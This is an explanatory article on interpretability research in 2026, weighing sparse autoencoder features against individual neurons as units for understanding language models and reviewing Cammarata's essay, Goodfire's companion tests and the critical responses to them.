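The other response is to describe the learned directions, or features, of a sparse autoencoder instead of the neurons. There are usually many more features than neurons. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder first computes how active each feature is:

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

It then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_d z + b. The columns of W_d are the features' directions, each with length 1, and b and c are constants. Training minimizes

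‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the balance. For example, the cat, car and clock directions add up to zero, so the vector for a lone cat can be written as 1 × cat or as 1.5 × cat + 0.5 × car + 0.5 × clock. Both rebuild it perfectly, but with λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favors the one with a single concept. The penalty also makes the autoencoder tend to underestimate how strongly a concept is present. Here, an activity of 0.95 gives a total loss of 0.0975, slightly lower than the 0.1 for the correct value of 1.

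Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied one set of 4,096 features in most detail. To compare features with neurons, they scored how well an explanation fit examples from the whole range of activations. The scores covered 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons, with a median of 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant that no hypothesis came to mind. But one rater, who was also an author of the paper, gave all the scores. The rater didn't know which items were features but may have been able to guess.

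An automated test gave a similar result. Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and had to pick out the tokens it promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The individual cases are stronger evidence. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and forcing it to its maximum made the model write Arabic. No single neuron represented Arabic script in this way, and the one that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. These languages rarely occur together, so they are the sort of concepts whose representations overlap in toy models.

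### What the replacement costs

The autoencoder's reconstruction never exactly matches the original activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction, the increase in loss was 21% of the increase from setting them all to zero. They report this as recovering 79% of the loss, and their largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that such percentages are misleading. A commenter there gives the example of a model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 with an autoencoder inserted and to 13 with the activations wiped out. The autoencoder recovers 10/11 of the difference, or 91%, yet a model with a loss of 3 is far less capable than one with a loss of 2. Bushnaq prefers to measure how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. By that measure, inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually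 leaves it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's compute.

Accurate reconstruction wouldn't show that the features are real either. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes an experiment that sorted activations into clusters and replaced each activation with its cluster's center. This method doesn't treat activations as sums of concepts, but it explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders and less than better ones. StefanHex considers the result evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders.

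Features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained, whereas a given network's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that autoencoders can behave similarly without learning the same features.

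A deeper problem is that the autoencoder's features may not match the quantities the network uses. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model look up facts about elephants, while others use size, whether of an animal or a house. A dictionary of animals describes the elephant lookup simply but connects the parts that use size to a thousand features. With a dictionary of attributes, size is a single feature, but the elephant lookup connects to fifty. Including both sets doesn't help, because either one already adds up to the whole vector, so each would have to appear at reduced strength and neither would match the numbers the model uses.

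### How defenders reply

In the discussion of Bushnaq's example, one commenter argues that a good dictionary should learn only the attributes, since an animal in the example is just a bundle of them. Bushnaq replies that this wouldn't make the parts that look up elephants any easier to understand. The example is hypothetical, so how often real models work this way is an open question. Another commenter accepts that autoencoders greatly reduce a model's performance but expects them to be useful anyway. This commenter would judge them by how much they help with practical tasks. That is a reasonable defense of using autoencoders to look for clues, but not of relying on them for a complete account of a computation.

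Bricken and colleagues partly answer the worry about studying a proxy. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, without information about how the network later uses them, so the Arabic feature's sensible effect on the output is independent evidence that the network uses something close to it. They also found a matching feature in a second transformer trained from a different random start, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

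Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capitalization or punctuation. Together they covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't random, but the autoencoders divided that region up differently. Building an autoencoder from features that recur across runs made it more stable without making it less accurate. These results are encouraging for people who use the stable features, but they don't show that those features are the right units, because the same bias in the training method could produce the same feature 96 times.

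Comparisons between features and neurons since 2023 have had mixed results. Features did far better in Paulo and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, while Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of features. Kopf and colleagues concluded that neurons were more reliably described than features, but their neurons and features came from different models, so the type of unit may not explain the difference.

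Bushnaq suggests starting from the weights, an approach called parameter decomposition. Researchers would divide a network's weights into simple parts, then see which directions each part reads from and writes to, without requiring all the parts to share one dictionary. Work on this approach continued in 2026, and in June Bushnaq published an exploration of using it in fine-tuning.

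## Whether neurons are the right unit in current language models

By 2026, few interpretability tools for language models worked with neurons. Most worked with directions that researchers had to learn or construct, using sparse autoencoders, probes or other methods. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in a 26,000-word essay that the field had turned away from neurons because it had misread its early evidence. He had helped produce much of that evidence by co-writing *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's 2023 project on describing neurons.

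Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses Goodfire's methods in production, according to Latent Space. Goodfire gains if customers believe that models can be understood, so it matters whether people outside the company can confirm the claims. Several outside responses appeared within about six weeks.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If he is right, the neuron detects one feature and only seems to detect several because people name it after objects.

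Photographs of cats and cars can't settle whether the neuron detects a V shape or detects cats and cars, because they fit both explanations equally well. If Cammarata is right about the V shape, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with the V hidden should not. The V-shape explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs, and for the whiskers and shiny car fronts in the synthesized images that persuaded Olah and colleagues that the meanings were unrelated.

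Cammarata has also changed his mind about *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, in which a car detector's signal spreads into dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from those neurons. He has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. If he is right, there is little reason to think the network was storing the car signal there. This removes evidence for superposition but doesn't show that superposition is absent.

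The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the late layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look even worse. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition caused mixed neurons, the small networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

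These retraining experiments are the best evidence in the essay, because Cammarata changed the suspected cause and observed the result. They concern image classifiers, though. In the toy models, superposition helped most when concepts were numerous and rare, and a language model has to handle far more rare concepts than a network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes.

### How a neuron picks up more meanings

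Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to a narrow feature, then adds related ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the passages that most activated the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, he found that they were also adding related features.

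Both explanations allow a neuron to respond to things that look different. Under superposition, the network could have combined concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one thing a neuron responds to gives almost no help in predicting the others. Under recursive generalization, each new thing a neuron comes to respond to should be related to something it already detected.

It is hard to decide what counts as related, because almost any two concepts can be linked through intermediate steps. For example, "do it yourself" can be linked to tobacco through home repair, plumbing and pipes. A fair test would show judges what a neuron detected early in training, along with two things detected only later, one by that neuron and one by another. If the judges couldn't pick the one from the same neuron more than half the time, the supposed relationships would exist only in the observer's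 interpretation.

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many also respond to a few related things. Around 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for other models, including very large ones such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata cautions that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down the range of activations someone looks, how deep the neurons are in the network, and what the observer counts as "one thing". One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An observer could count each neuron as having one job or several. In sets that he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share of strong activations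 that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, but he says these samples were small. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but kept one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

The tool can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it does. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. The example supports Cammarata's view that some polysemanticity comes from poor tools, but it also shows how a determined investigator can keep looking until a stray activation makes sense.

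Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable because later parts of the network can tell the signs apart, but it raises the share that appear to have one main job. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have different jobs at the two poles.

Cammarata contrasts his estimate with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become. A better comparison would be to run the same audit on random mixtures of neurons. If those also scored 90%, the estimate would reflect how readily the auditors find patterns more than how interpretable neurons are. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT,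 annotators found patterns slightly more often for random directions than for the model's own coordinates.

### Goodfire's technical tests

In the companion paper, published on 10 November, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues test three ways neurons could fail as units. Neurons might have no identifiable roles of their own, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict anything.

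The tests use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, an MLP block consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

To test sparsity, the researchers kept the strongest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. According to inneratom-ai, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts the router chose in each layer. Zeroing the others raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

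This result helps with a problem from earlier studies, in which descriptions fit a neuron's strongest activations but not its ordinary ones. If ordinary activations barely affect the model, a description that ignores them loses little. But the set of strong neurons changes from token to token, so nobody could delete 92.2% of the neurons permanently. Sparsity also doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron could be quiet on most tokens and still fire strongly on cats, tax law and semicolons. The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average. If every token normally had the same loss, a 290% rise on one token in a hundred and no change elsewhere would produce the same figure.

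### Grouping a neuron's roles into modes

For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced each neuron's connections to the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. They call each set of connections a subcircuit, and they clustered each neuron's subcircuits into groups called modes. Two passages about different subjects belong to the same mode if the network handles them the same way.

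Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the others. Where several modes mattered, there were few, and the researchers could describe each one. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Modes improve on groups of similar-looking passages because they are based on the model's computation, but the number of modes still depends on how finely the researcher divides the clusters. A neuron that detects dog heads through separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs could be counted as having one mode or two. Weighting modes by their causal effect also makes rare ones count for little. This suits a description of what a neuron usually does, but the rare mode may matter most to someone looking for a dangerous behavior that almost never occurs.

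Causal analyses also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even these analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues included baselines with random directions, which are the right comparison for a claim about the neuron basis. A randomly initialized network would instead test whether training produced the modes.

### How much the descriptions predict

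Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this test fairly easy to pass. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado but is described as a neuron for US states. The judge would accept every Colorado passage, and if one random passage in 50 mentions a state, it would wrongly accept 2% of the random ones, for an accuracy of 99% on a balanced test. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the mistake, because the judge would accept them even though the neuron doesn't fire on them.

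An accuracy of 95% also means less when firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. It would flag nine or ten of those 10 passages and about 500 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. The result shows that the descriptions usually identify the right subject, but not that anyone could use them to find a neuron's firings in ordinary text.

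A second test simulated each neuron's activation token by token. Ablating a neuron raises the model's loss, and replacing its activations with simulated ones reverses part of that increase. In the high-activation range, the simulations reversed 73% of the increase that any simulation could reverse. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and simulation could reverse at most 0.008 of that, these simulations would reverse about 0.006.

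This is a more useful measure than correlation because it gives the most weight to errors that affect the model. But how hard it is to score well depends on the passages. Suppose a neuron's activations on three tokens are 8, 10 and 12, and the damage grows with the square of the error. Always guessing 10 would repair 97% of the damage without understanding the text. Scoring well is harder when the simulator must also find the few tokens on which the neuron fires.

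In the last test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be very hard to do by luck, so the descriptions must capture something that drives the neurons. They could still miss other things that do. For example, a description that covered only a neuron's Colorado mode could be enough to produce an extreme activation, even though it left out the tornado mode.

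### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, approached the question from the output side. Their first post, published on 23 November, revisits three reasons researchers gave up on neurons: the same neuron fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

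On the first, they argue that a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still do one thing. Their example is neuron 2760, which promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts. To see how typical this neuron is, they used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

In the earlier example with three concepts and two neurons, a negative activation in neuron 1 raises the readouts for "car" and "clock" together, and neuron 2 determines which of the two is higher. If language models stored concepts in superposition like this, such double contributions should be common. Shone and Dunlap found them to be rare.

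The 1% figure may be too low, because the basic J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens and could miss a second contribution that no single token expresses. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't imply that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The same neuron could add one concept in one context and a different concept, at its other pole, in another context.

To address the second objection, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters for tracing circuits. If an output vector meant "Texas" in one layer and something else ten layers later, a description of the neuron would do little to explain how later neurons used its output.

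The third objection was partly right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and several interpretable paths led to the answer. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable, though anyone who wants to remove it has to deal with all of them.

This work is useful support for Goodfire's position because it comes from another organization and uses a different method, but the agreement is only partial. Tigges and colleagues describe what a neuron does within its circuits, while Shone and Dunlap describe what it writes, and neither result directly confirms that 90% of poles have one main job. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study unlearning (training a model to forget hazardous information) and found that most of the methods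 they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Sparsity in 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons. inneratom-ai capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token to stay within that limit.

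In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
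| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A complete account of how the largest Gemma model handles a single token would therefore involve several hundred thousand neurons, even if each one were easy to interpret. Narrower questions need far fewer. Arora and colleagues controlled the choice between "is" and "are" with about 100 neurons, because they only had to preserve the difference between two scores.

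Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit allows a smaller absolute rise: 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 for one with a loss of 3.0. Staying within the smaller rise probably requires more neurons.

The study also revises Goodfire's figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues kept all the neurons in the shared expert active but did not count them. Once inneratom-ai included them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The two percentages imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, since (320 + 500)/(4,096 + 500) is about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them, so about 88% could be removed at each token, compared with 92.2% by Goodfire's count.

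The router may also make expert neurons look more specialized than they are. If a router sends mainly punctuation to one expert, that expert's neurons can fire on little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

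The post's title, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, overstates its results. Cammarata's main claim is about what neurons mean, and a model could use 286,000 neurons at a token even if each had a perfectly clear meaning. The study does undermine the hope that sparsity alone will keep explanations of large models short. The next part is to be a labeling study that tests the 90% estimate directly.

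### Should theory expect superposition here?

Much of the argument against neurons as the right unit rests on superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Her claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

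One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere in a network would cause too much interference. In a space with d dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so reading one concept picks up a little of every other concept that is present. With 100 other concepts present in 10,000 dimensions, the typical error is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. A network might tolerate that in one place, but if the neurons were also in superposition, each layer would read a noisy vector, add its own errors and pass the combined error to the next layer. Linsefors argues that correcting these errors probably isn't worthwhile.

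She also sees much more need for compression in the residual stream, which has to carry what every layer adds. Her last reason is that VPD, a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the blocks performed many more separate functions than they have neurons, one would expect more active parts than neurons. However, the count would be too low if VPD missed rarely used parts.

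Neurons could still be the right unit even though language models store more facts than they have neurons, because a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own. A hundred neurons for general concepts can form 161,700 different groups of three. Shone and Dunlap's finding that models recall facts through many related neurons is consistent with this. However, researchers would have to understand the groups as well as the individual neurons.

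Turner, Wu and Batson take the opposite view of neurons in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), which Anthropic published two months before Cammarata's essay. They write that each activation contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context. This is a starting assumption of their work rather than a result. It may conflict with Shone and Dunlap's finding less than it seems, because a neuron for Colorado could contribute to separate features for states, mountains and place names, all of which relate to Colorado.

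Their main concern would remain even if every neuron were easy to interpret. Neurons in different layers are connected through the residual stream, and the strength of the direct connection between two of them is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input weights. Because so many directions share the stream, this number can be large even for unrelated units. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Linsefors also expects compression in the residual stream, so on both views each neuron could be interpretable while the weights remain a poor guide to how neurons interact.

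### Testing on unfamiliar text

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents it drew on. The concern is that the results might hold on ordinary text but fail where people most need an explanation. Researchers began reverse engineering language models partly to explain and anticipate problematic behavior in new situations. An account that works only on familiar documents wouldn't do this, and it might reveal no more than a careful reading of the prompt would.

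The post proposes several harder kinds of text: random puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to provoke strange behavior, jailbreaks, and documents that developers give special weight in training, such as system prompts. They are worth trying because the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT changed with the dataset. If a description written from ordinary text still predicted a neuron's activations during a jailbreak, that would be much stronger evidence for the description than 95% accuracy against random passages.

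This is a dispute about facts, and more experiments can settle it. They can also settle whether a V alone activates the cat-and-car neuron, whether independent raters agree with the 90% estimate, and whether neurons beat random directions on the same tests.

### What "interpretable" has to mean

Those experiments would not settle every disagreement. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts poles with one main job, while Hilton is talking about understanding how the model works. Someone could know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons combine to plan an essay or find a bug, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion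 pairs. Hilton's figure is hard to check because nobody has defined what understanding 100% of a model would involve, but it shows that he would consider a list of neuron descriptions far from sufficient.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata himself calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and Potts commented before the companion paper, which provides measurements. Potts's second point is harder to answer. If neurons are good units, researchers can skip training a sparse autoencoder and avoid its reconstruction errors, but they would still have to work out how those units carry out any complicated task.

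Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports his view that the claim stretches "readable" too far. A researcher could accept all of Goodfire's numbers and still agree with Nanda. A neuron whose strong activations fit one sentence is readable in the sense that it has a useful label, but the label doesn't specify exactly what happens on every input, as a line of a computer program does.

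Cammarata concedes that his findings are not a full solution, and he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that some people online hailed his essay as a major moment in the history of science, and that he thinks some have taken his claims too far.
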